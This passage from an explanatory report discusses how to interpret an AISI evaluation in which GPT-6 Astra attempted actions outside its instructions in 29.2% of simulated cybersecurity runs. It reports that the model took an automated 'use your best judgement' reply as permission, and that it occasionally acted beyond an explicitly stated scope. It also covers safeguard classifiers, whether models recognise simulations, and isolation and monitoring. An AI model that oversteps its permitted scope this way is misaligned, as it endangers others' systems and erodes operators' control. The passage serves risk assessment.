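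AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, because it wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The rate therefore describes the model without some of its usual safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's later test of what the models can do, likewise states that its results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged".

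Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real computer was attacked. This kept the test safe, but Help Net Security reports that AISI considers it the main limitation of the results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may take more risks because it believes that nothing is real, which would make 29.2% too high for real environments, or behave more carefully because it suspects a test, which would make it too low. More runs in the same simulation would not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

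The rate also partly reflects how AISI chose to answer the model's requests for permission. GPT-6 Astra often asked before it acted, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped it. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed the behaviour.

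The estimate also has sampling error. For example, if a rate of 29.2% came from 14 of 48 runs, the exact 95% interval would be 17% to 44%. With 140 of 480 runs, it would be about 25% to 34%. If many of the runs repeated a few scenarios, the uncertainty about new scenarios would be larger than either interval implies, as it was for the chemical pipeline with nine substances.

To forecast how often the behaviour would occur in public use, an assessor would need at least two further numbers: the share of sessions that resemble the tested scenarios, and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The contribution to p from these sessions is

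share of similar sessions × rate in those sessions × share of attempts not blocked.

Suppose that the rate of 29.2% carries over to real use. If one session in 100,000 is similar to the tested ones and the safeguards miss 1% of attempts, the result is about 3 in 100 million sessions. If one session in 1,000 is similar and the safeguards miss half of the attempts, the result is about 1.5 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times as high. The difference between a measured rate of 17% and one of 44% matters little compared with that range. The formula also leaves out failures in sessions unlike the tested ones. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls finding failures that earlier models did not show an "urgent and open technical question".

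The figure is more useful for comparing models. If all three faced the same scenarios and instructions, the rise from zero to 6.3% and then 29.2% is evidence that the newest model is more inclined to act outside its instructions in this kind of task. The comparison could still mislead if some models recognise a simulation more readily than others. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, because with 48 clean runs the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure probability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes of OpenAI's own tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

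A company that already runs the model on cybersecurity tasks can use the number more directly, because its sessions may well resemble the tested ones. According to Help Net Security, AISI suggests that isolating the model from other systems and monitoring it may be necessary in addition to OpenAI's safeguards. Suppose that isolation costs £10 per session, always works and prevents an incident that would cost £100,000. Isolation then pays for itself if the chance of an incident without it is above one in 10,000 per session. If every session resembles the tests and the 29.2% carries over, isolation is worth its cost unless the safeguards already stop more than 99.96% of attempts. The company doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 17% or 44% to make this decision, because that threshold is above 99.9% at either rate.
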